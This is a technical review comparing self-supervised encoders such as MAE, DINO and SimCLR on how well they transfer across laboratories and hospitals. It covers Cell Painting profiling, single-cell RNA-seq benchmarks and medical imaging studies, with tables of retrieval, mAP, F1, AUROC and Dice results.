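In Cell Painting, a laboratory grows cells in plates of small wells, treats each well with a compound or a genetic change, stains parts of the cells with fluorescent dyes and photographs them. Researchers then look for treatments that change the cells in similar ways. The usual software, CellProfiler, outlines each cell and measures hand-designed features.

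Abdelmoula, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing morphological profiling with self-supervised learning through comparative insights into representation learning*, trained MAE, iTPN, DINO and DINOv2 on images from seven laboratories of the JUMP Cell Painting consortium. Like MAE, iTPN reconstructs masked patches, but its encoder processes the image at several resolutions. The training set covers 119,876 compounds in 87 batches and contains 353,607 images with five colour channels each, or 1.77 million single-channel images. Abdelmoula and colleagues call DINO contrastive, but it uses no negative examples, so their study compares masked reconstruction with self-distillation and a hybrid, and includes no contrastive method such as SimCLR.

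All four encoders trained for 400 epochs on the same pictures, but their recipes differed in more than the objective:

| | MAE and iTPN | DINO and DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ViT-Base for MAE, a hierarchical version for iTPN | ViT-Base |
| Crops per picture | Four of 224 pixels, from areas dense with cells | Two of 480 pixels and eight of 128 |
| Augmentations | Cropping and flips | Cropping, flips, blur, random brightness and contrast |
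| Batch size | 256 for MAE, 64 for iTPN | 512 |
| Target | Pixels and their Fourier transform | Teacher's output, plus masked patches for DINOv2 |

The brightness and contrast changes matter most here because images from different laboratories often differ in intensity. The theory of nuisance variance predicts that an augmentation imitating such a difference helps an encoder discard it. Only DINO and DINOv2 were trained with these brightness and contrast changes.

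Abdelmoula and colleagues froze the encoders and tested them by retrieval. Given one compound's profile, the task is to rank profiles from other batches so that those of the same compound come first. Average precision scores the ranking. If a compound has two other replicates and they rank first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, so the average precision is 0.75. The mean of this score over a compound's replicates is its mean average precision (mAP).

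One test set contains 302 compounds that every laboratory had measured. After batch correction, DINOv2 retrieved 129 of them with an mAP of at least 0.75, DINO 128, iTPN 107, CellProfiler 90 and MAE 53. The two masked models, iTPN and MAE, differ by 54 compounds, while iTPN and DINO differ by only 21, so the design of the encoder may matter as much as the choice between reconstruction and self-distillation. Abdelmoula and colleagues suggest that MAE may need much more data. DINO and DINOv2 were the most consistent across laboratories, while iTPN was weaker at two of them and CellProfiler did poorly at another.

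### Rankings before and after batch correction

Even within one laboratory, differences between batches can hide the effects of compounds. Abdelmoula and colleagues corrected the encoders' features in three steps. The first, sphering, finds a linear transformation that makes the features of untreated control wells from all batches uncorrelated and equally variable, then applies it to every well. The second subtracts each plate's median and divides by the typical deviation from it. The third, Harmony, groups similar wells into clusters and shifts the batches within each cluster towards one another.

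They measured the effect on 59,145 compounds from an eighth laboratory, whose images they had kept out of pretraining. Only 982 of these compounds appeared in more than one batch, and the rest served as distractors. In the table, "retrieved" is the percentage of compounds that a model ranked significantly better than chance, and the arrows show the change from raw to corrected features.

| Model | Retrieved, 2 replicates | mAP, 2 replicates | Retrieved, 6 or more | mAP, 6 or more |
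|---|---|---|---|---|
| CellProfiler | 3.9 → 42.4 | 0.1 → 8.7 | 23.1 → 96.7 | 0.8 → 30.2 |
| MAE | 13.0 → 31.5 | 2.2 → 3.1 | 51.8 → 100 | 6.0 → 16.4 |
| iTPN | 19.7 → 41.9 | 4.3 → 8.7 | 48.2 → 100 | 14.4 → 29.8 |
| DINO | 9.4 → 54.6 | 2.7 → 13.9 | 31.9 → 100 | 10.9 → 41.6 |
| DINOv2 | 11.4 → 61.1 | 3.0 → 13.7 | 36.2 → 100 | 12.8 → 42.0 |

Before correction, both masked models retrieved more compounds than DINO and DINOv2, and iTPN also had the highest mAP. After correction, DINO and DINOv2 were clearly ahead. Self-distillation may have made differences between batches more prominent, but in a form that simple corrections could remove. Alternatively, sphering may help for reasons unrelated to batches. It gives every direction a similar weight, which would favour an encoder that stores useful information in directions with little variance. The published results do not show which explanation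 is right. In either case, the self-distilled models still needed batch correction.

The encoders were not trained on data from the eighth laboratory, but the correction used that laboratory's control wells and batch labels, and every query and candidate came from there. The result is good evidence that DINO's features remain useful at a new laboratory that can calibrate them on its own data, but it does not show that a classifier trained at one laboratory would work at another. Abdelmoula and colleagues found it harder to align data from different laboratories than to align batches within one. Harmony also cannot apply an existing correction to a new batch, so each new batch requires reprocessing all the data.

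They also trained DINOv2 on 591,101 pictures of 58,662 compounds from a single laboratory. This version had about 1.7 times as many pictures as the one trained on seven laboratories, but its mAP was lower (35.7 per cent, compared with 42.0) for compounds with six or more replicates at the eighth laboratory. They credit chemical diversity for the gain from using seven laboratories, but the number of laboratories increased along with the number of compounds, and either could explain it. The gain is about half the gap between iTPN and DINO.

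### Results at four more laboratories

Abdelmoula and colleagues next applied the frozen encoders to the EU-OPENSCREEN dataset, in which four other sites tested 2,464 compounds. All four used liver cancer cells (HepG2), and the FMP site also used U2OS, the bone cancer cells from pretraining. The images have four colour channels instead of five. The task was to retrieve different compounds that share a biological pathway or a mechanism of action, meaning the way a compound affects the cell.

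Averaged over the five combinations of site and cell type, DINOv2's mAP for mechanisms was 31 per cent higher than CellProfiler's, and DINO's was 37 per cent higher. The absolute gains were small, from 2.4 per cent for CellProfiler to 3.2 for DINOv2 and 3.3 for DINO. The table shows the results by laboratory, which are more informative. It gives the percentage of mechanisms retrieved, followed by the percentage of pathways at the broader of the two levels tested.

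| Model | FMP, U2OS | FMP, HepG2 | IMTM, HepG2 | MEDINA, HepG2 | USC, HepG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CellProfiler | 7 / 31 | 9 / 37 | 11 / 51 | 15 / 39 | 11 / 36 |
| MAE | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 48 | 10 / 49 | 2 / 35 |
| iTPN | 0 / 4 | 0 / 17 | 6 / 57 | 13 / 48 | 10 / 46 |
| DINO | 15 / 57 | 12 / 55 | 13 / 58 | 23 / 60 | 17 / 62 |
| DINOv2 | 13 / 55 | 10 / 52 | 12 / 56 | 21 / 60 | 20 / 61 |

An encoder can lead in such a table because its features are better everywhere or because it loses less at difficult laboratories. The mechanism results mostly suggest better features everywhere. DINO was ahead of both masked models at every site, but its results for HepG2 cells varied by 11 points between sites, about as much as MAE's. For pathways, however, DINO's results varied by only 7 points and MAE's by 46. iTPN almost matched DINO at IMTM but was 38 points behind at FMP. Both masked models also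 failed at FMP on U2OS cells, so an unfamiliar cell type cannot be the whole explanation. Something about that laboratory's images is a more likely cause.

This is the best evidence in the study that self-distillation is more stable between laboratories, but much of it depends on one site. The study also gives no matching score from the training laboratories, so readers cannot calculate how much each encoder's performance fell at a new one. The difference in augmentation could also explain the pattern, since MAE and iTPN were trained without random changes in brightness.

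DINO and DINOv2 did not score highest on every measure. MAE had a higher mAP than DINO for pathways in HepG2 cells at three of the four sites, although it retrieved fewer pathways at all four. The selection of compounds may have affected this result. Abdelmoula and colleagues kept only compounds with a detectable effect, and different encoders may detect different ones. They gave this as their reason for not filtering in another test on cells with silenced genes. An encoder left with fewer compounds would get a higher mAP by chance, because even a random ranking scores higher with fewer candidates.

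Another exception came from BBBC021, a set of breast cancer images with 12 mechanisms of action. A nearest-neighbour classifier that could not match a compound to itself reached 91.3 per cent accuracy with DINOv2, 86.4 with DINO, 79.6 with iTPN and 68.9 with MAE. When matches from the same batch were also excluded, iTPN came first. This suggests that some of DINO and DINOv2's lead came from comparisons within a batch.

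### Cell-DINO and tests with matched augmentations

In *Cell-DINO*, Moutakanni, Couprie and colleagues (2025) applied the DINOv2 recipe to cell images and compared it with MAE and SimCLR. For each dataset, the three encoders had the same architecture and training images. By default, the baselines also used Cell-DINO's augmentations, which include random brightness and contrast changes for each channel. This comparison therefore comes closer to testing the objective alone, and it adds a truly contrastive method, SimCLR.

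| Task | MAE | SimCLR | Cell-DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein location, whole picture (F1) | 38.6 | 62.9 | 65.5 |
| Cell line, whole picture (F1) | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.3 |
| Protein location, single cell (F1) | 58.2 | 65.2 | 78.5 |
| Cell line, single cell (F1) | 72.7 | 79.0 | 86.4 |
| Mechanism of action (area under precision-recall curve) | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Identity of the treatment (accuracy) | 23.7 | 25.4 | 29.4 |

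F1 combines the proportion of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the proportion of true cases it finds. Cell-DINO led on five of the six tasks, and SimCLR beat MAE on the same five. On whole pictures, MAE identified the cell line as well as SimCLR but scored 27 points below Cell-DINO on protein location. A cell line affects the whole picture, whereas a protein's location may affect only part of one channel. This agrees with the theory that reconstruction favours whatever accounts for most of the pixel variance.

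None of this measures transfer between sites, because Moutakanni and colleagues describe no held-out batch or laboratory for the comparison. They tested the effect of batch correction on a screen of 1,571 drugs, but did not include SimCLR or the matched MAE. Without correction, Cell-DINO's score for mechanisms of action fell 28 per cent, from 7.67 to 5.48. The score fell 36 per cent for OpenPhenom, a released model pretrained by masked reconstruction, and 19 per cent for SubCell, which combines masked reconstruction with supervised training. SubCell also scored higher than Cell-DINO without correction, at 6.18. These released models also differ in training data, so their ranking is weak evidence about objectives. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that Cell-DINO is less prone to encoding batch effects than other approaches.

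Retrieval from one laboratory to another is a more direct test. In *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026) withheld one JUMP laboratory and used its wells as queries to find the same compounds in data from the others. Recall within the ten nearest wells was 0.170 for SubCell, 0.156 for a DINOv3 encoder pretrained on photographs and 0.094 for OpenPhenom. Of the two models with masked pretraining, SubCell therefore scored above the self-distilled DINOv3 encoder and OpenPhenom below it. All three had received the same contrastive fine-tuning on treatment labels, so these figures do not test pretraining alone. They are also not fully independent of the test site, because the withheld laboratory was used to determine when training stopped.

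Treis and colleagues also showed that good retrieval within a study does not always carry over to a new batch. In gene-knockout images, they blacked out everything around each cell. SubCell kept 94 per cent of its mAP for replicates on different plates, but only 32 per cent of its recall when the queries came from a withheld batch. The two metrics have different scales, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But a developer who looked only at mAP would conclude that removing the background did almost no harm.

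### Mixing batches and preserving biology in gene-expression data

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, but the resulting counts also depend on the laboratory, the sequencing method and the reagents. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) explains that researchers adapt SimCLR to these data by treating each cell as an image and training the encoder to match two altered copies of its gene counts.

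*scSSL-Bench* (Ovcharenko, Barkmann and colleagues, 2025) compared nineteen methods on nine datasets. The general-purpose methods, including SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam (which resembles BYOL but has no slow teacher), all used the same small encoder and augmentations. The augmentations set some genes to zero, added noise, swapped values within a cell and exchanged values with another cell. Setting genes to zero worked best, even against augmentations designed to combine similar cells from different batches. This masking only creates a view, and the encoder doesn't have to predict the missing values.

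The benchmark scores conservation of biology and mixing of batches separately, then combines the two scores using Luecken and colleagues' weights, which favour conservation. Each score uses several metrics, including cLISI for conservation and kBET and iLISI for mixing. The table gives conservation first and mixing second. Ovcharenko and colleagues rescaled the scores within each dataset, so a zero is the bottom of that dataset's range and does not mean that no biology was conserved.

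| Method | Pancreas | Mouse cells | Human immune cells | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.63 |
| BYOL | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.71 |
| SimSiam | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.15 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.10 / 0.65 |
| scVI | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.25 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| PCA | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.54 / 0.30 | 0.64 / 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.25 |

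In all four datasets, BYOL mixed batches better than SimCLR but preserved less biology. SimSiam lost a similar amount of biology, with little or no improvement in mixing. Because the encoder and augmentations were the same, this is unusually direct evidence that contrastive learning behaves differently from methods without negatives. A plausible reason is that negatives force the encoder to keep different cells apart, which preserves differences between cell types but can also preserve differences between batches.

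scVI is a variational autoencoder that learns by reconstructing gene counts. It preserved the most biology of the four trained methods in every dataset, but its mixing was inconsistent. Principal component analysis (PCA), which makes no attempt to remove batch effects, mixed poorly almost everywhere. On the large Immune Cell Atlas, scGPT, a generative transformer pretrained on tens of millions of cells, scored 0.98 for conservation and 0.49 for mixing after fine-tuning, compared with 0.56 and 0.75 for SimCLR.

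The generative models seem to preserve more biology, but reconstruction may not be the reason. scVI and the fine-tuned scGPT use batch labels during training, and Ovcharenko and colleagues attribute the two models' strong results to this. An autoencoder that receives the batch as an extra input can reconstruct batch-specific counts without storing the batch in its representation. MAE does not receive this input. The benchmark has no plain masked autoencoder with the same encoder as SimCLR, so it cannot rank masked reconstruction against the other two objectives.

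The ranking also depends on the weight given to conservation. On the mouse cells, with a weight of 0.6, SimCLR scores 0.58 overall and scVI 0.54. With a weight of 0.8, SimCLR would score 0.55 and scVI 0.63. The order changes at a weight of about two thirds, and there is no technical reason to prefer a weight above or below that. A biologist who wants to find rare cell types should give conservation more weight than one who wants to combine common types from many laboratories.

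Other settings also affect the trade-off between preserving biology and mixing batches. Larger representations preserved more biology but mixed batches less well than smaller ones. Keeping SimCLR's projection head after training generally improved mixing slightly but preserved less biology. A difference between two objectives may therefore partly reflect how their developers chose these settings.

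### Accuracy on studies left out of training

Mixing scores would be useful for choosing an encoder if they predicted accuracy at a new laboratory. This can be roughly checked with results from Ovcharenko and colleagues, who left out each of four pancreas studies in turn, trained on the rest, and labelled the cells in the missing study with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The table shows the mixing score on the pancreas data beside the average macro F1 over the four studies. Macro F1 gives every cell type equal weight, however rare.

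| Method | Mixing score | Macro F1 on left-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| CLAIRE | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| VICReg | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| SimCLR | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| scVI | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| BYOL | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| SimSiam | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| PCA | 0.27 | 0.12 |

CLEAR and CLAIRE are contrastive methods designed for single-cell data. Unlike CLEAR, CLAIRE uses a form of cross-batch consistency training that pairs similar cells from different batches. Their batch-mixing scores were at opposite ends of the range, but they were equally accurate on the left-out studies. BYOL mixed batches slightly better than SimCLR but was less accurate on all four studies. Barlow Twins, like VICReg, uses no negatives.

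Good mixing was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate transfer in this dataset. One reason may be that a nearest-neighbour classifier can label a new cell correctly if the cell is closer to its own type than to other types, even when the batches do not overlap completely. CLAIRE's success did not extend to the Immune Cell Atlas, where its macro F1 on a left-out sequencing method was 0.44, compared with 0.79 for SimCLR and 0.68 for BYOL.

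### The case for masked autoencoders

Richter, Bahrami and colleagues (2025), in *Delineating the effective use of self-supervised learning in single-cell genomics*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They pretrained on more than 20 million cells and found that masked autoencoders outperformed BYOL and Barlow Twins, which they call contrastive methods and which used noise and masking as augmentations. All the models used fully connected networks and 19,331 genes. Some of the masked autoencoders hid genes at random, while others hid whole gene programmes, which are sets of genes that work together.

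The choice of objective mattered for frozen features, but hardly at all once the encoder was fine-tuned on a large labelled set from the same source. With frozen encoders and a nearest-neighbour classifier, masking gene programmes gave a macro F1 of 0.67 for cell types, and random masking gave 0.65. Barlow Twins reached 0.55 and BYOL 0.51. Another masking method, predicting one gene programme from another, scored only 0.36. After fine-tuning, all six methods scored 0.81 or 0.82, and a supervised model without pretraining also reached 0.82.

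Much of the disagreement with *scSSL-Bench* disappears when only the methods both groups tested are compared. BYOL and Barlow Twins were also among the weaker methods on Ovcharenko and colleagues' left-out studies. SimCLR and VICReg did much better on those studies, but Richter and colleagues did not test them. The closest method to a masked autoencoder in *scSSL-Bench* is scBERT, a transformer pretrained to predict masked gene values. Its average macro F1 on the left-out pancreas studies was 0.76, above BYOL and Barlow Twins but below SimCLR and VICReg. This ranking is compatible with both papers, but it is only suggestive because scBERT has a different architecture and far more pretraining data.

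The remaining differences are in task, metric, augmentation and dataset size. Richter and colleagues' main benchmark measures cell typing on test data from the same collection as the training data, and an encoder can do well on it without mixing batches. The batch-correction scores in *scSSL-Bench* directly reward mixing, which masked reconstruction does not particularly encourage. Ovcharenko and colleagues also gave their joint embedding methods more varied augmentations, including the exchange of values between cells. Finally, they trained on each dataset separately, with between about 7,000 and 1.1 million cells, and masked autoencoders may benefit more from 20 million.

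Richter and colleagues tested transfer to five datasets published after their training collection. Self-supervised pretraining improved cell typing on these datasets, for example raising macro F1 from 0.09 to 0.18 in a study of humans and other great apes. That experiment compared a pretrained model with a purely supervised one, but it did not compare masked autoencoders with BYOL or Barlow Twins. Neither benchmark includes a direct test, which would train a masked autoencoder, SimCLR and BYOL on the same cells with the same encoder and then measure their accuracy on a study left out of training.

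## Controlled comparisons across hospitals: medical images

Researchers who study medical images use the term "out-of-distribution" for at least three kinds of test. The images may come from another hospital, another type of scanner (MRI instead of CT, for example) or another task, as when researchers use an encoder pretrained on retinal images to classify blood cells. Only the first kind measures institutional shift. Tests also differ in whether researchers apply a finished classifier to the new data or train a new one on it. Results from the second procedure are of little use to a hospital with no labels.

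Early studies rarely compared pretraining objectives at outside hospitals. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) combined supervised pretraining on photographs with contrastive learning on medical images, a method called REMEDIS, but did not compare different self-supervised objectives. BenchMD (2023) tested several pretraining methods on seven types of medical data, with outside hospitals as test sites, and found that none did well on all seven.

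### Tumour detection at a fifth hospital

Camelyon17 is a set of lymph-node images from five hospitals, included in WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. Models are trained on images from three of the hospitals, tuned on a fourth and tested on the fifth. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) uses Camelyon17 to compare SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL with four autoencoders and a supervised network. All eight models had the same type of encoder (DenseNet-121), training images and augmentations, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the training objective. However, the autoencoders reconstruct whole images without masking, so they are only a rough guide to MAE. Three of them are variational, which means they add noise to the representation and keep its distribution close to a Gaussian.

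Shi and colleagues froze each encoder and trained two linear classifiers on it, one with labels from the training hospitals and one with labels for a tenth of the fifth hospital's images. They reported the second classifier's accuracy and the difference between the two accuracies, so subtraction gives the first classifier's accuracy. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Encoder | Training hospitals | Fifth hospital, original classifier | Fifth hospital, retrained classifier |
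|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 83.8 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| Variational autoencoders (mean of three) | 87.7 | 49.7 | 87.8 |
| SimCLR | 93.1 | 84.4 | 92.7 |
| SimSiam | 89.8 | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| BYOL | 91.3 | 79.6 | 89.9 |
| Supervised | 90.3 | 79.4 | 86.8 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are the least sensitive to the change of hospital. Their measure compares the first column with the last, so it applies only if the new hospital can supply labels. Without those labels, the variational autoencoders did no better than guessing, while the three joint embedding methods were still 79 to 84 per cent accurate.

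Entanglement would explain this pattern. With the entangled output $t + 0.5s$ (tumour signal plus half the stain's darkness), a uniformly darker stain at the new hospital raises every output by the same amount. The old threshold then puts nearly every image in one class, but a new threshold works as well as the old one did at the original hospital. Retraining the classifier therefore hides entanglement, and many of the studies below retrain it.

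Shi and colleagues also made confounded versions of the dataset, the most extreme of which took images of only one class from each training hospital. With that version, the original classifier's accuracy at the fifth hospital fell from 84.4 to 79.6 per cent for SimCLR, from 79.6 to 77.0 for BYOL and from 79.4 to 67.5 for the supervised network. Accuracy for the plain autoencoder fell to 40.6, which is worse than guessing, but for the variational autoencoders it rose from 49.7 to 73.3. Confounding is unlikely to have caused that improvement, and the autoencoders' accuracy probably depends on where the fifth hospital's stain happens to lie relative to the boundary that the classifier learned.

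With a classifier retrained on the fifth hospital's own labels, confounding lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 92.7 to 85.8 per cent and BYOL's from 89.9 to 74.8, but that of the variational autoencoders only from 87.8 to 85.6. BYOL's drop must come largely from its encoder, since retraining the classifier did not remove it. This fits the theory that a joint embedding method can encode a shared site signature in place of the content of interest, while reconstruction has to represent both. BYOL's results varied by about 5 points between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

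Reconstruction seems to preserve information about tumours, but in a form that does not carry over to a new stain. Joint embedding produces classifiers that transfer better, but it can lose information when site and label are strongly confounded.

### Chest X-rays at two other institutions

*Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026) compared three starting points for fine-tuning: DINOv2, DINOv3 and supervised training on ImageNet. All the encoders were released models pretrained on photographs. The researchers fine-tuned them on MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, and tested them for seven findings on ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, and CheXpert, from Stanford. The table gives AUROC in per cent for images of 512 by 512 pixels. "Local" models were trained on the target dataset itself.

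| Encoder and starting point | ChestX-ray14, local | ChestX-ray14, from Boston | CheXpert, local | CheXpert, from Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ImageNet | 77.6 | 76.7 | 82.0 | 79.7 |
| Transformer, DINOv2 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| Transformer, DINOv3 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 80.6 |
| Convolutional, ImageNet | 78.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 79.8 |
| Convolutional, DINOv3 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 80.7 |

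The Boston models scored 0.9 to 2.7 points lower than the local ones. This gap is measured against locally trained models, not against the Boston models' own scores in Boston, although Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues call it a drop from internal to external performance. It is arguably the more useful figure, because the difficulty of the test cases cannot explain it. The Boston models were trained on more images (153,255, compared with 77,870 for ChestX-ray14 and 115,449 for CheXpert), which may have narrowed the gap.

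The transformer that started from ImageNet had the smallest gap on ChestX-ray14 but also the lowest external score, so ranking by the gap would again favour the worst model. DINOv3 was best at both outside institutions. With the transformer, it led ImageNet by 1.3 and 0.9 points there, compared with 1.6 and 1.0 points for local models. This suggests that DINOv3's features are somewhat better in general but not especially resistant to a change of hospital.

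Image size mattered about as much as the starting point. At 224 by 224 pixels, DINOv3 led DINOv2 by only 0.1 points on each external dataset. Moving to 512 pixels raised external AUROC by 0.8 to 1.5 points, depending on the model and dataset.

The study includes no reconstruction or contrastive method, so it cannot be used to rank the three objectives. Its comparison of self-distillation with supervised training is also only loosely controlled, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on far more photographs than the ImageNet models. Still, it shows that a self-distilled encoder can keep a modest advantage at an outside hospital after full fine-tuning.

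That advantage also depends on label quality. In a separate experiment on Vietnamese X-rays, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues changed 40 per cent of the positive training labels to negative and 10 per cent of the negative ones to positive. DINOv3's score fell from 90.3 to 77.9 per cent, while ImageNet's fell from 86.4 to 80.7 and so ended higher. Many hospital datasets take their labels from software that reads radiology reports, so such errors are realistic, although usually less severe.

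### Knee X-rays with internal and external scores

*Self-Supervised Learning for Knee Osteoarthritis* (Rajamohan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four joint embedding methods more directly, each pretrained with a ResNet-34 encoder on the same 57,325 knee images. MoCo is contrastive, Barlow Twins and VICReg use no negatives, and CNN-JEPA predicts the representations of masked regions. The models were then fine-tuned to predict whether a knee would deteriorate within four years. Training labels came from one research cohort, OAI, and the external test used another, MOST. The table gives AUROC after fine-tuning with 10 or 25 per cent of the labels.

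| Pretraining | OAI, 10% | MOST, 10% | OAI, 25% | MOST, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, supervised | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.618 | 0.645 |
| MoCo | 0.603 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.679 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.589 | 0.608 | 0.632 | 0.669 |
| VICReg | 0.586 | 0.615 | 0.653 | 0.689 |
| CNN-JEPA | 0.640 | 0.670 | 0.622 | 0.648 |
| ConVIRT, images and reports | 0.655 | 0.701 | 0.673 | 0.722 |

Every model scored higher on the external cohort than on the internal one, probably because the outcome was easier to predict in MOST, where patients were selected differently. The difference in accuracy between the cohorts therefore can't be used to measure robustness, but the external scores can still be used to rank the methods.

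That ranking is unstable. CNN-JEPA led the other image-only methods by at least 3 points with 10 per cent of the labels but came last among them with 25 per cent, and its own score fell despite the extra data. Differences of a few points between these objectives are therefore hard to interpret. The test is also easier for the image-only methods than a true external test, because their pretraining set included unlabelled images from MOST, though not from the test patients.

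ConVIRT, which applies a contrastive loss to X-rays and their reports, had the best external score at both label levels. Its 84,294 pairs came only from NYU Langone Health, so its pretraining included no MOST images. It was also pretrained on more images than the others, and on reports that described the features radiologists considered worth mentioning. Either difference could matter more than the form of the loss. On a different task, grading the current severity of arthritis, ConVIRT did slightly worse than ImageNet pretraining after fine-tuning (0.627 against 0.646 balanced accuracy). Rajamohan and colleagues attribute this to the hospital's data, which came only from patients who already had the disease.

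The study also tested MAE for severity grading and found no consistent improvement over ImageNet. It did not include MAE in the prognosis comparison, so it gives no external score for masked reconstruction.

### Segmentation across hospitals and from CT to MRI

Masked reconstruction does better when the task is to outline an organ or tumour. In *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks*, Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026) pretrained nine methods on the same 10,412 CT scans with the same type of transformer encoder. The methods included SimMIM, which predicts masked pixels much as MAE does; the self-distillation methods DINO and iBOT; a contrastive method; and SMIT, a hybrid that Jiang and Veeraraghavan had developed earlier. SMIT predicts masked pixels and also matches a teacher's output for the masked patches and for the whole image. They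 then fine-tuned each encoder with labelled scans.

SMIT had the highest overall accuracy across nine segmentation tasks, by the paper's count. SimMIM, DINO and iBOT generally came next, ahead of contrastive learning. The differences were largest with only five labelled scans and, for organs, mostly disappeared as the number of labelled scans grew.

Segmenting lung tumours in CT scans tests a change of hospital, which most of these tasks do not. The 377 training scans came from the MAASTRO clinic in the Netherlands, and the 196 test scans came from Jiang and Veeraraghavan's own institution, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. The patients' treatment also differed, with radiotherapy for the Dutch patients and immunotherapy for the American ones. The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines coincide and 0 when they do not overlap.

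| Pretraining | Dice score at the other hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.69 |
| Contrastive | 0.70 |
| DINO | 0.71 |
| iBOT | 0.71 |
| SimMIM | 0.72 |
| SMIT | 0.73 |

Pretraining of any kind helped, but the scores for SMIT and contrastive learning differed by only 0.03, while scores for individual patients had a standard deviation of about 0.2. How much performance drops between hospitals is unknown because there is no matching score for Dutch patients. The pretraining scans also included institutional cases, so the encoders may already have been trained on unlabelled scans from the test hospital.

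The contrastive method was also handicapped because its views differed only by random cropping, a setting in which SimCLR loses much of its accuracy on photographs. Crops of one CT scan share its noise and contrast dye, which could be enough to tell scans apart. The result is better evidence against contrastive learning with weak augmentation than against contrastive learning in general. The type of task may also have contributed, because a contrastive loss on whole crops does not directly reward the local detail needed to draw an outline.

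Jiang and Veeraraghavan also tested transfer from CT to MRI, where image brightness comes from a different physical process. None of the encoders was pretrained on MRI scans. After fine-tuning on 40 scans of each type, SMIT still reached an average Dice score of 0.79 for abdominal organs in MRI, compared with 0.80 in CT. For lung tumours, most methods scored higher in MRI than in CT, although the MRI test had only 17 patients.

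The models learned from labelled MRI scans before the test, and their internal features changed substantially at every layer during that training. The result therefore supports the conclusion that a hospital with a few dozen labelled scans of its own can probably adapt a CT encoder. It does not show how well a finished CT model would perform at a second hospital without labels, even though CT scans from different hospitals look more alike than a CT scan and an MRI scan do.

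### Masked autoencoders and DINOv2 on retinas and brains

Eye hospitals have some of the largest unlabelled image collections in medicine, and they use both MAE and DINOv2. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the site of the pretraining data matters for either objective. They pretrained each one twice, once on 904,170 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and once on the same number from a diabetes screening programme in Shanghai. The average age was 69 in London and 47 in Shanghai, the cameras were different, and diabetic retinopathy was about six times as common in the London cohort.

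They then adapted the four encoders to six public datasets from several countries, using both fine-tuning and linear probing. This gave 12 comparisons between London and Shanghai pretraining for each objective. The pretraining site made a significant difference in four of the 12 comparisons for MAE, with Shanghai ahead in three, and in two of the 12 for DINOv2, with London ahead in both. The difference between four and two is too small to show that DINOv2 depends less on its pretraining site.

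Results on new patients from the original sites were similar. On Shanghai data, London pretraining did as well as Shanghai pretraining in every comparison. On London data, the London encoders were significantly better in three of 12 comparisons, all three on stroke prediction. Yet the two cohorts formed clear clusters in visualisations of the representations. This is another case in which an encoder represents site without obvious harm to accuracy, at least when the final classifier trains on labels from the target dataset, as it did throughout this study.

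Age had a clearer effect than site. In one test on London patients, the Shanghai encoder's AUROC for diabetic retinopathy was 0.073 higher than the London encoder's among people under 40, but 0.047 lower among those over 70. Each encoder did better on the age group that was more common in its pretraining data than in the other's. These differences partly cancelled out in the overall scores. Adding synthetic images of the missing age groups reduced the gap, so Zhou, Wang and colleagues recommend considering the composition of pretraining data as well as its size.

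*Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model for Detecting Ocular and Systemic Diseases?* (2025) compares self-distillation and masked reconstruction at external sites, but with different pretraining data. Its DINOv2 models learned from ordinary photographs and its masked autoencoder, RETFound, from retinal images, so any difference in performance could come from the objective or the images. Model size also complicates the comparison. On one external test for diabetic retinopathy, the large DINOv2 had a kappa (agreement with the true grade beyond chance) of 0.31 and the medium one 0.21. On another test they scored nearly the same, at 0.36 and 0.37.

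*Towards generalisable foundation models for brain MRI* describes a better-controlled comparison. The researchers trained SwAV, SimCLR, MoCo v3, MAE and DINOv2 under identical conditions, and DINOv2 was consistently the best at classifying Alzheimer's disease and grading tumours. They used one dataset for each task and made the comparison to choose an objective for their model, BrainFound. They describe the evaluation on outside datasets separately. The ranking is good evidence about which objective suits brain MRI, but it does not establish whether DINOv2's lead would persist at an outside hospital.

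### Transfer to other tasks and detection of unfamiliar images

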